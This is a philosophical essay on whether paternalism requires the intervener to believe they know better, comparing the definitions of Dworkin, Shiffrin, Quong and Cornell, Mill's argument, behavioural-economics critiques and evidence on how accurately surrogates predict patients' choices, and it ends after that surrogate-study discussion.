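# Does Paternalism Require Knowing Better Than the Person?

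## What is paternalism, and what does it mean to know better?

Paternalism is interfering with a person, without their consent, for their own good. States do it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets, make workers pay into a pension, or forbid swimming where no lifeguard is on duty. A doctor does it by keeping a diagnosis from a patient, and a husband does it by hiding sleeping pills from his depressed wife. In each case, an intervener (an individual, an institution or a government) replaces someone else's decision with their own, on the ground that the other person will be better off.

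People usually use the word "paternalism" as a complaint, since adults resent being treated like children. Yet many of the same people, as Begon notes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, want the state to require seatbelts, ban the sale of heroin and prohibit contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. Few philosophers reject all paternalism or accept all of it. Most critics claim only a presumption against it, and the debate is about what paternalism is and what makes it wrong when it is wrong.

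Part of the trouble seems to be that someone who overrules another adult about that adult's own life appears to claim to know better. We will call this claim the epistemic superiority premise ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). The premise is that the intervener knows or judges better than the person what is good for the person, or how to achieve it. Philosophers have disputed whether every paternalist makes this claim, and whether the permissibility of interfering depends on the claim being true.

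### Dworkin's three conditions

The most widely used definition comes from the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An intervener acts paternalistically towards a person by doing something, or by omitting to do it, when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The intervener does this without the person's consent.
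3. The intervener does it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare (or stop it getting worse), or otherwise promote the person's interests, values or good.

Suppose a friend sees a smoker's packet of cigarettes on the kitchen table and hides it on top of a cupboard while the smoker is in the shower.

The interference is clear, because the smoker could have lit a cigarette afterwards and now cannot. Dworkin still finds this condition the hardest to get right. He imagines a wife who hides her own sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, cannot take them. She acts for his good and without his consent, but the pills are hers, so it is unclear what liberty he has lost. The same doubt would arise if a friend only kept their own cigarettes out of the smoker's reach.

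The smoker in the shower has neither consented nor objected, so acting without someone's consent is broader than acting against their will. Begon takes a starker example from the philosopher Daniel Groll, in which a doctor fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery and so operates before the patient wakes. This is paternalistic even if the patient would have agreed. Advance permission changes the case. Dworkin's early 1970s essay *Paternalism*, which shares its title with the encyclopedia entry, recalls Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he shouted once he heard the Sirens. Dworkin adds the more ordinary case of a man who knows that he breaks his resolutions and asks a friend to refuse him later. If the smoker had said last week, "Hide them, and don't give in when I beg," the friend would only be keeping a promise.

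The reason for interfering also matters. A friend who hides the packet because smoke makes them cough is looking after themselves. Motives are often mixed, and Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strict. Laws raise the same problem. His early essay describes how the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a law requiring motorcycle helmets partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense. Dworkin thought little of this reasoning, but it shows how a court can defend a law that legislators passed to protect riders on grounds unrelated to the riders' good.

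The third condition requires only that the friend believe hiding the packet will do the smoker good. The belief need not be true. A friend who hides chocolate cigarettes, thinking they are real, has still acted paternalistically. The condition also includes no comparison between the friend's judgment and the smoker's, but other definitions do. Some make it part of the intervener's motive, while Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, makes it part of what the act expresses, namely that the intervener knows better.

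Definitions also differ over what counts as interfering. In his early essay, Dworkin wrote of the person "being coerced", which hardly describes putting a packet on top of a cupboard. His later wording covers lying and withholding information that someone has a right to. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein go further and apply "paternalism" to "nudges", which change how someone presents a choice without removing any options. Putting the fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is an example. Dworkin objects that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with smokers' liberty, and that Thaler and Sunstein could just as well say "benevolence" as "paternalism".

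### Soft and hard, weak and strong

Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are involuntary or uninformed, whereas hard paternalism also interferes with voluntary, informed ones. The usual example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn them. Mill allows an official, or anyone else, to seize the walker and turn them back. He reasons that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the walker "does not desire to fall into the river". On that reasoning, the rescue scarcely interferes with liberty, and some would say it is not paternalism.

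Mill then adds a limit. When harm is possible but not certain, he thinks only the walker can judge whether the reason for crossing is worth the risk. A bystander should then only warn the walker, unless the walker is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think. This limit makes the example permit much less interference than it first seemed to. Cigarettes might harm any particular smoker but are not certain to, so Mill's permission to seize the walker does not extend to taking away a smoker's cigarettes.

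In Dworkin's retelling, the walker speaks only Japanese and the bystander cannot explain the danger. A soft paternalist holds the walker back just long enough to find out whether they know about the bridge, and lets go if they do know and intend to die. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to hold on even then. To justify the first grab, the bystander needs to know the state of the bridge and have some doubt whether the walker knows it too, but needs no view about the walker's life. To justify holding on after the walker has understood, the bystander needs a further reason, and the obvious candidate is a better view of what is good for the walker than the walker has.

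The boundary between voluntary and non-voluntary choices is blurred. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who gave soft paternalism its standard form, held that coercion, ignorance, emotional disturbance, bad reasoning and lack of thought can each make a choice less than voluntary. Few choices are free of all five, so voluntariness comes in degrees. Begon reports the philosopher Richard Arneson's objection that soft paternalists must attach enormous moral importance to the difference between a choice that just misses the threshold for voluntariness and one that just meets it. For example, it is hard to say whether a smoker who lights up half asleep, out of thirty years' habit, meets that threshold.

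Weak paternalism corrects only a person's means to their own ends, while strong paternalism also corrects the ends. Suppose a driver cares more about safety than convenience but leaves the seatbelt off. A weak paternalist can insist on the belt because it serves what the driver already wants. If the driver has thought it over and really does prefer the convenience, only a strong paternalist can insist. The same is true of Dworkin's motorcyclist, who would rather feel the wind in their hair than be safe. Dworkin also describes the difference as one between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. A weak paternalist may restrain a man who jumps from a window expecting to float to the ground, but not a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

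Some cases are harder to classify. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, describes a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet but does not want a head injury, knows that a helmet is the best protection against one, and agrees with safety campaigners about the odds. The rider has made no factual mistake and has no peculiar goal, but thinks the ride is worth the risk. The disagreement is about how much risk a given pleasure is worth, and Davies finds it unclear whether that is a disagreement about means, ends or something else. Much ordinary safety policy applies to people like this rider, so these unclear cases are not rare.

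Begon points out that some writers use "soft" and "hard" for the distinction that Dworkin calls weak and strong, and that others speak of "means" and "ends" paternalism. But Dworkin's soft/hard distinction is different from his weak/strong one, and the same act can be both weak and hard. Suppose the smoker wants to quit, knows what cigarettes do, and calmly decides to have one anyway. Hiding the packet is then weak paternalism because it serves the smoker's own end, and hard paternalism because it blocks a voluntary and informed choice.

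### Four things an intervener might know better

"I know better" is incomplete until someone says what about. The friend might know better than the smoker on any of these matters:

- The facts: the smoker believes that a low-tar brand is harmless, and the friend knows that it isn't.
- The means to the smoker's ends: the smoker plans to quit by carrying a full packet everywhere as a test of character, and the friend can see how that will go.
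- What is worth wanting: the smoker would take thirty more years with cigarettes over forty without, and the friend thinks this a bad bargain.
- Whether the smoker will carry out their own decision: the smoker has resolved to stop tonight, and the friend, who has watched four such resolutions fail, expects this one to last until breakfast.

Oliver (2023), in *The authors of our own lives*, discusses four limits on human reasoning that Julian Le Grand and Bill New offer as possible grounds for state paternalism. People have limited imagination, so someone in their twenties struggles to picture being seventy and saves too little. They have limited objectivity, so they are overconfident and attend to evidence that suits them. They also have limited technical ability when a decision calls for difficult sums, and limited willpower. The list does not include mistakes about what is worth wanting.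 Le Grand and New are concerned with people who fail to achieve what they themselves would want on reflection, so the limits they list are possible grounds for weak paternalism.

*Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) divides practical reason into three powers: recognising that an end is worth considering, choosing among the ends one recognises, and acting to achieve the chosen end. In Cholbi's example, a recovered alcoholic wants their adult child not to drink. The parent could keep the child from ever thinking of alcohol as an option, by avoiding restaurants that serve it and changing the channel when it is advertised. The parent could exaggerate the dangers, so that the child considers drinking and decides against it. Or, if the child has already chosen not to drink, the parent could conceal an invitation to the pub. Concealing the invitation shows distrust only of the child's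 ability to stick to a plan, whereas the other two methods show distrust of the child's judgment about what to aim at. Cholbi uses this difference to explain why strong paternalism generally seems worse than weak paternalism.

A claim to know what is worth wanting can appeal to either of two standards. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) distinguishes the judgment that a person is mistaken by a standard within their own outlook, including that of their "true" or "ideal" self, from the judgment that they are mistaken by a standard outside it. The friend may think that the smoker, who dotes on a young grandchild, undervalues those ten years by the smoker's own standards. Or the friend may think that ten years of life outweigh any number of cigarettes, whatever the smoker cares about. Evidence about the smoker could confirm the first view, but to support the second, the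 friend also needs a theory of what makes a life go well.

Predicting that someone's resolution will fail is different again, because the two people may agree on everything else. Begon describes hiding the cigarettes of someone who wants to stop smoking as trusting their judgment while distrusting their will. A friend who hides them is predicting that the smoker will give in. The friend doesn't need more self-control than the smoker to predict this, and may smoke too.

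A claim to know better can be limited to one subject, and it need not be a claim to expertise. Cholbi observes that someone may think they know better than another person about money but not about diet, and that they may be only competent with money while the other person is a complete beginner. An expert could then act paternalistically towards them both. A claim to know better also need not be a judgment of anyone's worth. Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that a state does not lower a citizen's moral status by acting on a justified low opinion of the citizen's reasoning or willpower.

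### Three questions about the premise

Suppose the smoker comes out of the shower, finds the packet gone, and loses their temper. They might make three complaints, which people tend to make together in an argument. "You think I'm an idiot" is a complaint about what the friend believes. With "You have no idea what's good for me", the smoker claims that the belief is false, or that the friend has no grounds for it. "It's my life" isn't a claim about knowledge, and the smoker could say it while admitting that the friend is right about everything.

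They correspond to three questions about the epistemic superiority premise, which the following sections discuss in turn. Must an intervener believe they know better to count as a paternalist? Must the belief be true, or at least well supported, for the interference to be justified? And if it is true, does that justify interfering?

Confusing these questions makes it seem easier than it is to infer from people's poor reasoning that an intervener would do better. In *Justifying state interventions*, a London School of Economics thesis, New objects that existing discussions of paternalism do not explain why the state should know better than the individual, even if individuals often reason poorly. New thinks the state can judge better when the benefits or costs lie far in the future, when people cannot easily get direct experience of what they are choosing, and when the technical details are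 hard to follow. These reasons depend on the kind of decision, so a general list of human errors does not establish them.

Whether an intervener knows better is also a separate question from whether the intervener may act. Oliver opposes paternalist policy on two separate grounds. The first is that policy makers cannot discern what people desire for their own lives, which denies that they know better. The second is that people should be free to pursue their own desires as long as they harm nobody else. A perfect way of discerning desires would answer the first objection but not the second. The philosopher Jonathan Parry has recently defended a view of the second sort. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), which announces Parry's paper, competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they have a right to control the use of their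 bodies and property.

A friend of twenty years knows things about the smoker that a ministry does not. Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, reject the idea that this closer knowledge makes paternalism between intimates less wrong.

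## Must a paternalist believe that they know better?

The leading definitions of paternalism differ a good deal over what an intervener has to think, and on one of them it makes no difference what the intervener thinks. Many philosophers still write as if paternalists must think that they know better. Cholbi, describing one family of theories, speaks of paternalists as putting "their own presumably superior judgments" in place of the person's. But when the smoker says "You think I'm an idiot", the friend who hid the cigarettes might answer, "I don't. I just thought you'd be better off without them." If the friend means it, either the friend was not a paternalist or paternalists need not think that they know better.

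### Shiffrin's comparison

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin put a comparison at the centre of paternalism in a 2000 article on contract law. The article defends the unconscionability doctrine, which lets courts refuse to enforce grossly one-sided contracts, against the charge that it is paternalistic. Cornell quotes her definition in full. An intervener's act or omission is paternalistic if:

- (a) it aims to have, or to avoid, an effect on the person or their sphere of legitimate agency;
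- (b) it involves substituting the intervener's judgment or agency for the person's;
- (c) it concerns the person's own interests, or matters that legitimately lie within the person's control; and
- (d) the intervener acts on the ground that, on those matters, their own judgment or agency is (or is likely to be) "in some respect, superior" to the person's.

Clause (d) comes close to the epistemic superiority premise but is weaker. An intervener can meet it without being sure they are right, since "likely" is enough. They can also believe the person is wiser overall, since superiority in one respect is enough. The words "or agency" cover an intervener who doesn't claim better judgment, only a better chance of getting the thing done.

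Shiffrin does not require a paternalist to act for the person's own good. She would count as paternalist a park ranger who stops someone from attempting a difficult climb because an accident would leave the climber's spouse grief-stricken, and a conference participant who takes over another's question to phrase it better. Begon reports that few people share Shiffrin's intuitions about these cases, and most writers limit clause (c) to the person's benefit.

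Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, argues that anyone who does this can drop clause (d) as well. In his view, the clause explains why someone acts paternalistically but isn't part of what it means to do so. His own definition, which he frames for governments, requires only that a policy aim to replace a judgment or action that is properly a person's own with the policy-maker's decision about what that person should do, for that person's benefit.

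Dropping the clause matters only if people sometimes take over a decision for someone's good without thinking they would decide it better. This is uncommon but does happen. Suppose someone comes home exhausted and finds that their partner has already chosen next year's health insurance for them. The partner thinks the person would have chosen just as well, but wanted to save them an evening with the brochures. Hausman's definition, extended to individuals, would make this paternalism. On Shiffrin's definition, it is paternalism only if the partner claims to judge better whether to spare the person that evening. A defender of Shiffrin could say that the partner does claim this. The partner would then be claiming better judgment about whether the person should have to make the decision, rather than about which insurance to choose.

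### Quong's negative judgment

Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, offers a "judgemental definition" in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). Begon quotes its two conditions. First, the intervener tries to improve the person's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values with regard to a particular decision or situation the person faces. Second, the intervener acts because of a negative judgment about the person's ability to make the right decision, or to manage the situation, in a way that effectively advances those interests. The abilities Quong has in mind are practical reasoning, willpower and the management of emotions.

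This wording compares the person with what the decision requires, whereas Shiffrin's compares the person with the intervener. Someone can make either judgment without making the other. A theatre critic can think an actor unfit to play Hamlet without thinking himself able to play the part, and a chess grandmaster can think herself slightly better than another without having a low opinion of the other's chess.

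Quong's second condition assumes that the person has the relevant facts. He also exempts anyone who acts because the person blamelessly lacks those facts, on the grounds that this involves no negative judgment. Suppose a manufacturer recalls the smoker's brand over contaminated filters, and the friend hears the news while the smoker is in the shower. If the friend then hides the packet, the friend knows better than the smoker but is not acting paternalistically on Quong's definition. Begon presumes that culpable ignorance is different, as it would be if the smoker had left the recall notice unopened for a week. On Shiffrin's wording, the better-informed friend may well count as a paternalist, because a judgment that takes account of more facts is superior in some respect.

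So Quong's definition distinguishes between kinds of superior knowledge, but it might still imply some comparison between the two people. Turner notes that when Quong explains what is insulting about paternalism, he writes that the intervener "frequently" thinks the other person lacks judgment or willpower but doesn't think this of themselves. "Frequently" suggests that Quong does not think interveners always make this contrast.

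Turner also distinguishes two meanings of "I know better". It can mean that I would decide better than you about your own good, such as whether you should smoke, or that I manage my life better than you manage yours. Turner argues that paternalism does not require the second claim. The state as an abstract institution cannot make it, because the state has no appetites to control and "doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts". Legislators can make it, but they can just as well vote for a tax on sugary drinks with their own habits in mind.

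A comparison about the individual's good is harder to avoid. If the friend expects to choose as badly for the smoker as the smoker would, hiding the packet is pointless. Quong's first condition requires the friend to be trying to improve things, and it isn't sensible to attempt that by replacing one bad decision with an equally bad one. His two conditions together therefore seem to commit a sensible intervener to thinking that interfering will turn out better than leaving the person alone.

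This compares two outcomes, though, and need not rank two people's judgment. Hausman remarks that we can be confident someone will choose less wisely in a rage or a panic, even if we don't know what the right choice is. An office worker might hide a furious colleague's phone for an hour to delay a resignation email. The worker may have no idea whether the colleague should resign. They are comparing the colleague now with the same colleague an hour later, and they claim to know better only that now is a bad time to decide.

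### Ryan's weaker condition

In *Paternalism: An Analysis*, Ryan (2016) argues for replacing Dworkin's three conditions for paternalism. His own conditions don't include a judgment about the person's abilities. The intervener must act irrespective of what they believe the person wants, and because they have a "positive epistemic standing" that the act may or will improve the person's welfare. Ryan allows that some paternalistic acts do not interfere with anyone's autonomy.

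The attitude in question is towards the claim that the act may or will help, and the word "may" makes this condition easy to meet. A grandmother who puts a second helping on a guest's plate without asking seems to meet both conditions, since she thinks the food may do the guest good and would serve it whatever the guest wanted. She need not have considered whether the guest is a good judge of their own appetite.

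The fact that the grandmother acted on her own judgment and ignored the guest's doesn't show that she ranked the two. People often ignore an opinion without having rated it, and she may not have thought of the guest as having one. If paternalism can be this thoughtless, it doesn't require believing that one knows better.

How much evidence the intervener needs depends on what "standing" means. If it requires good grounds, a friend who hides the cigarettes on a baseless hunch is not a paternalist, but if any favourable opinion is enough, the friend is one. The friend who mistakes chocolate cigarettes for real ones could be a paternalist on either meaning, because a false belief can rest on good grounds.

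### Cornell and what the act expresses

Cornell keeps the comparison but doesn't make it depend on what the intervener believes. On his definition, a paternalistic act gives the person some benefit, though perhaps not a net one, and implicitly expresses the claim that the intervener knows better than the person what will benefit them. The benefit condition rules out merely shouting "I know better than you" at somebody. The test is how a reasonable observer would see the act, so a killer who sincerely means to send the victim to heaven is not a paternalist either.

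Cornell gives several arguments against defining paternalism by motive. One starts from the philosopher Judith Thomson's example of Alfred, who wants his dying wife dead sooner and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure. Surely Alfred may give it to her. His intention reflects badly on him but doesn't make the act wrong. Yet people treat the fact that a law is paternalistic as a reason against the law itself, so Cornell infers that paternalism must lie in the act and not in the motive. The inference fails if "paternalistic" is a criticism of the intervener, as "malicious" is. Cornell concedes that this position is plausible and that he can only suggest considerations against it.

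Cornell also thinks that people can be paternalistic by accident. A park ranger puts up a sign forbidding climbing to protect delicate lichens. She isn't thinking about the rock climbers, but they assume she is protecting them from themselves. A father gives his adult daughter a business suit, sincerely expecting her to like it, but she doesn't want an office job. Cornell holds that both acted paternalistically, and that explaining their intentions would not necessarily remove the wrong.

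The ranger's case is the weaker of the two, partly because of Cornell's own argument that what an act expresses depends on which justifications for it are available. Daylight saving time changes people's habits for their own benefit, but the government can tell each citizen that it does not doubt their judgment, since no one person can change the whole country's working hours. Cornell concludes that the policy expresses nothing insulting and is not paternalism. The ranger seems to have an equally innocent justification in the lichens. Her sign therefore seems no more paternalistic than the clock change, unless it matters that the climbers cannot see this justification from the sign.

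His argument from legislation is harder to answer. Some legislators who vote for a motorcycle helmet law may want to protect riders, while others worry about hospital bills, follow their constituents or repay a donation from a helmet manufacturer. Such a law has no single motive, yet people call it paternalistic with some confidence. Anyone who applies Shiffrin's or Quong's definition to it has to decide whose reasons count. Begon reports a related criticism by the philosopher Peter de Marneffe: if only motive matters, a feeble non-paternalistic reason is enough to make a law non-paternalistic, provided it really was the legislators' reason.

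### The definitions applied to cases

Suppose the smoker agrees that quitting would be best, and the friend doubts only that the smoker will manage it. Quong can call hiding the packet paternalism because his list includes willpower, and Shiffrin can because of the words "or agency". Cornell adds in a footnote that "knowing better" should include cases in which the act expresses that the intervener is better "as an agent". All three therefore rely on something other than knowledge to reach the usual verdict that the friend is acting paternalistically. If the smoker says, "I know, I'll be smoking again by lunch", the two agree about what is good, what it would take and what is likely to happen. Anyone who still calls the friend a paternalist has to give up the idea that paternalists must think they *know* better, at least in the ordinary sense of the word.

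The comparison of judgments is much clearer in the case of Groll's surgeon, who operates before the patient can wake and refuse. The surgeon expects the patient to disagree about the operation and acts on the surgeon's own judgment, which satisfies Shiffrin's clause (d). Quong's definition fits a little less easily, because the surgeon may regard the patient as a sensible person who will get this one thing wrong. As Turner points out, thinking that someone makes errors in using an ability differs from thinking that they lack it. But Quong ties the negative judgment to a particular decision, so the definition probably covers the surgeon.

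On Cornell's view, the answer seems to depend on whether the operation could safely have waited. If the patient would have died before waking, the emergency justifies operating without implying anything about the patient's judgment, so the operation expresses no claim to know better, even if the surgeon's real reason was to avoid being refused. Readers who still feel that the surgeon acted paternalistically have some reason to prefer a definition based on motive.

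In Quong's test case, he refuses to lend a friend £50 because he fears that the friend will spend it on heroin. He argues that Shiffrin cannot call this paternalism, because the money is his to control, not the friend's. Begon answers that the refusal is meant to influence what the friend does to their own body, which is the friend's to control. Her answer seems right, because clause (c) depends on what the refusal is directed at, not on who owns the money. Hausman gives a similar example from politics, of "tough-love" conservatives who would cut unemployment insurance because they believe it harms the unemployed by discouraging work.

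The loan example also shows that a lender can hold a belief about a friend without expressing it. A lender who says "You'd only spend it on heroin" clearly reveals an opinion of the friend. A lender with the same belief could lie and say "Sorry, I'm short this month," which reveals no such opinion. Both refusals are paternalistic on Shiffrin's and Quong's definitions, but on Cornell's it seems that only the blunt one could be.

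Shiffrin treats reasoned persuasion as the respectful alternative to paternalism, but Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can itself be paternalistic. It is paternalistic when the persuader acts out of distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in a matter within that person's sphere of agency. Suppose the smoker has set the weekend aside to decide about quitting, and the friend arrives on Friday night with forty pages on lung disease. Everything in the pages may be true, but the friend has intervened before the smoker could think the matter through.

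Tsai describes distrust of a person's capacity "to adequately recognize or weigh reasons that bear on her good". Like Quong's negative judgment, this distrust is not about the persuader's own capacity. Some comparison is involved when the friend offers a reason because the smoker would overlook it, since the friend has evidently not overlooked it. But the friend need not make any comparison if the smoker's trouble is weighing reasons. The friend may be just as bad at thinking about small risks, and may have brought the forty pages because a doctor wrote them.

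Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve it. The friend with the forty pages would then be claiming to know better how the smoker should think, but not necessarily how the smoker should live. Galley argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that keeping quiet can also be paternalistic, if we don't try to change someone's mind on a moral matter because we distrust their ability to engage with moral reasons. If Tsai and Galley are both right, a person can object to the same distrust whether it leads the friend to speak or to stay silent.

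The hardest case for a comparative definition is an intervener who doesn't think their judgment is better than the other person's. Cornell imagines two smokers who have often planned to quit together but never have. They arrange a two-week fishing trip in northern Canada, and one of them secretly removes the cigarettes they packed, telling the other only after the plane has taken off. Cornell thinks it matters that this friend smokes too, because it "blunts the implication of general superiority of judgment".

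Quong's definition easily covers the case, since the friend can have a low opinion of both smokers' willpower. Shiffrin's requires the friend's judgment or agency to be superior in some respect. That respect could be the ability to keep the other person from smoking. If two smokers hide each other's packets, each can be better than the other at this, because it is easier to hide someone else's cigarettes than to resist one's own. The superiority can't be strength of will, since each smoker would then need a stronger will than the other. Clause (d) compares the two people only with respect to one person's interests, so both smokers can satisfy it at the same time. In Turner's terms, each claims to do better about the other's good without claiming to run their own life better.

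### How much of the premise is left

Only Shiffrin's definition requires the intervener to believe something like the epistemic superiority premise, and it requires only a weak form. The intervener must believe that their judgment or agency is likely to be superior in some respect on the matter at hand. Cornell requires the act to express the claim, whether or not the intervener believes it. Quong and Tsai require the intervener to have a low opinion of how the person will handle things. Ryan and Hausman do not require even a low opinion.

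Paternalism therefore does not require the premise in its strict sense, the belief that one knows or judges better than the person. Cases of weak will are the strongest evidence against it, because the friend can agree with the smoker about everything and still seem to be a paternalist. Nearly every paternalist does seem to believe that the person may end up better off if the intervener acts than if left to handle the matter alone. Interveners can believe this because they know more, but also because they have a stronger will, are calmer at the time, or do not have the craving themselves.

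A claim to know better also doesn't distinguish paternalists from other people who overrule us. According to Begon, de Marneffe observes that a government also substitutes its judgment for its citizens' when it sets speed limits. A driver who thinks 90 miles an hour is safe on an empty road may find the limit as insulting as a seatbelt law, even though the limit is largely there to protect other people.

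## Are people the best judges of their own good?

A friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes need not believe they know better than the smoker, but they presumably hope to leave the smoker better off. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how well people judge their own good and whether anyone else would judge it better. Mill thought other people would usually judge it worse, and he based a famous argument against paternalism on that.

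### Mill's argument

Mill spreads the argument over several pages of chapter 4 of *On Liberty*. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Each person has the greatest interest in their own well-being. Unless there is a strong personal attachment, anyone else's interest in it is trifling, and society's is "fractional, and altogether indirect".
2. Each person also has the best means of knowing about it. Even an unremarkable person can find out far more about how they feel and what their circumstances are than any outsider can.
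3. Society lacks this knowledge and has to rely on general presumptions about people. These may be false, and society is as likely as not to misapply even the true ones to a particular case.
4. So when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".
5. The mistakes that people make against advice and warning do far less harm than letting others force them to do what those others think good for them.

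Mill allows others to advise a person, and even to press unwanted advice on them, but the person remains "the final judge".

The first step is about motive. The official who drafts a pension rule will not have to live on the pension. This step has less force against a spouse or an old friend, because Mill makes an exception for personal attachment. The second step is narrower than the slogan that people know best, because it covers only feelings and circumstances. A smoker knows how much a cigarette helps before a difficult phone call, but is no better placed than anyone else to know what smoke does to lungs. People can also fail to use the means of knowledge they have. The third step applies to laws more than to individuals, because a friend can tell apart people whom a law treats alike. "Smoking isn't worth it" may be true of most smokers but false of a man of ninety who has no other pleasures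 left.

Mill supports the fourth step largely with history. He admits that it is easy to imagine a public that forbids only what universal experience has condemned, but he asks where anyone has seen one. One of his examples is the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre in New England and in Britain under the Commonwealth. Mill trusts majorities more when they regulate conduct that affects other people, because they are then judging their own interests and will be right more often than wrong. He thinks that majorities regulating private conduct mostly consult their own tastes, since the interests at stake are somebody else's. The premise that people are the best judges of their own interests therefore supports both majority rule in public matters and liberty in private ones.

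Mill wanted a ban on paternalism towards competent adults, but as Dworkin points out in his early essay, an argument about odds can only support a presumption against it. Whether compulsion does more harm than good is a question of fact, and the evidence could favour compulsion. If officials found a kind of decision in which people regularly hurt themselves and a simple rule regularly helped, the five steps would give them no reason to drop the rule. Mill could reply that officials are too bad at spotting such exceptions to be trusted to look for them, but that is another factual claim, and seatbelt laws make it look doubtful.

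Some defenders of paternalism accept what Mill says about self-knowledge but deny that it settles much. Bill Glod, a libertarian writer, gives their reply in an essay drawing on the philosopher Jason Hanna's book *In Our Best Interest* (2018). People may know their own goals best without knowing the best means to them, and even someone who knows the means may lack the willpower. A heavy smoker who wants to live to see his grandchildren should probably quit, and forcing him to quit may serve that goal better than hoping he will manage it alone. The reply works only for weak paternalism. It also assumes that the intervener has ranked the smoker's goals correctly. Many smokers would say that their grandchildren matter more than cigarettes, but the intervener has to decide whether that statement or their smoking is better evidence of what they value.

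### The behavioural case against Mill

Over the past fifty years or so, psychologists and economists have catalogued many ways in which people choose badly by their own standards. People put off saving, an example of present bias (giving too little weight to the future). They also stick with existing arrangements, expect to be luckier than average, and overlook costs that nobody points out. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* describes three responses to these findings. Coercive paternalists infer that states should ban and require more things. Libertarian paternalists, including Sunstein and Thaler, prefer nudges such as warnings and automatic enrolment in pension plans. Antipaternalists would at most help people choose better, for instance by teaching them statistics.

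The philosopher Sarah Conly belongs to the first camp. In *Against Autonomy*, she defends coercion, arguing that the state may, and perhaps must, impose a ban when its benefits outweigh its costs. As Glod describes her position, she wants to help people achieve what they already value rather than change their values. Sunstein says coercive paternalists could ask his own side why it would offer only information to people whose mistakes wreck their lives.

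Sunstein favours nudges over bans partly because people who reject a nudge may have good reasons that the nudger hasn't thought of, and a nudge leaves them free to act on those reasons. The freedom to opt out therefore protects people from the nudger's ignorance, but only imperfectly. Automatic enrolment works because people tend to leave things as they are, and that same inertia keeps some people in plans that don't suit them.

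These findings damage Mill's first step more than his second. Having the greatest interest in their own pensions evidently doesn't make people pay attention to them. But present bias, inertia and optimism lead people to misjudge the facts or fail to act on their goals, while leaving their knowledge of their own feelings more or less intact. These failures also don't show that an official would do better, as New's objection in the opening section made clear. Sunstein and Thaler's own standard makes the official's task harder, because a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", and the official has to find out how they would judge.

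### What a planner would have to know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that planners cannot find out what they would need to know, including people's true preferences, the size of each bias, how the biases interact, and how far people already correct for them.

Suppose that a smoker, thinking calmly, would put the future harm from one cigarette at £1. With a lighter in hand, the smoker gives that harm only 70 per cent of its weight and so, leaving aside the price of the cigarette, lights up whenever the pleasure is worth more than 70p. A tax of 30p per cigarette would make the smoker light up only when the pleasure is worth more than £1, which is what the smoker would calmly choose.

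A smoker who thinks about cigarettes on a Sunday evening, without wanting one, may be underrating the pleasure, just as a smoker at a party underrates the harm. Both views are the smoker's own, and the planner has assumed, perhaps correctly, that the calm one is the true preference.

The planner also needs to know that the smoker gives the harm 70 per cent of its weight. If the planner wrongly believes the figure is 50 per cent, the tax will be 50p, and the smoker will give up cigarettes worth up to £1.20 to avoid £1 of harm. A single tax also has to cover everyone, so smokers with no present bias would pay the 30p and be worse off.

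Now suppose the smoker also exaggerates the danger, and believes that each cigarette does £1.40 of harm. Seventy per cent of that is 98p, so the two mistakes almost cancel out and the smoker already chooses nearly as well as the planner wants. The 30p tax would make the smoker's choices worse. So would a leaflet about the true risk, because the smoker would go back to counting only 70p of harm per cigarette. Such exaggeration is apparently common. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, cites earlier research showing that people overestimate the risks of smoking, and suggests that health officials leave these beliefs uncorrected because they push people towards the choices officials prefer.

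Finally, the smoker may know about the weakness and already guard against it, for example by buying packets of ten or leaving the packet with a neighbour. A planner who measures present bias in a laboratory, where the smoker has no such safeguards, will overestimate how much help the smoker needs. Once there is a tax, the smoker may also stop using these safeguards.

Sunstein calls this sort of worry Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among individuals. The worry is most serious for a policy that depends on precise figures, such as the cigarette tax.

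This argument has much less force against a seatbelt law. Nearly everyone wants to survive a crash, wearing a belt is a small burden, and a planner who misjudges drivers' carelessness by half will still reach the right answer. Sunstein accepts mandates in cases like this, where the evidence is very strong. Leaving the smoker alone amounts to a tax of zero, which is the right tax only if the smoker has no biases or they happen to cancel out. Antipaternalists can answer that people learn from their own mistakes, and that officials have less reason to learn from mistakes that harm others.

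### Would someone closer do better?

Some of the planner's ignorance comes from distance, but even people close to someone often misjudge what that person would choose. When a patient can no longer decide, doctors ask a surrogate, usually a relative or someone the patient has named, what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), reviewed 16 studies that put the same hypothetical illnesses to patients and their surrogates, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and more than 19,000 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked them or when the two had already talked about treatment.

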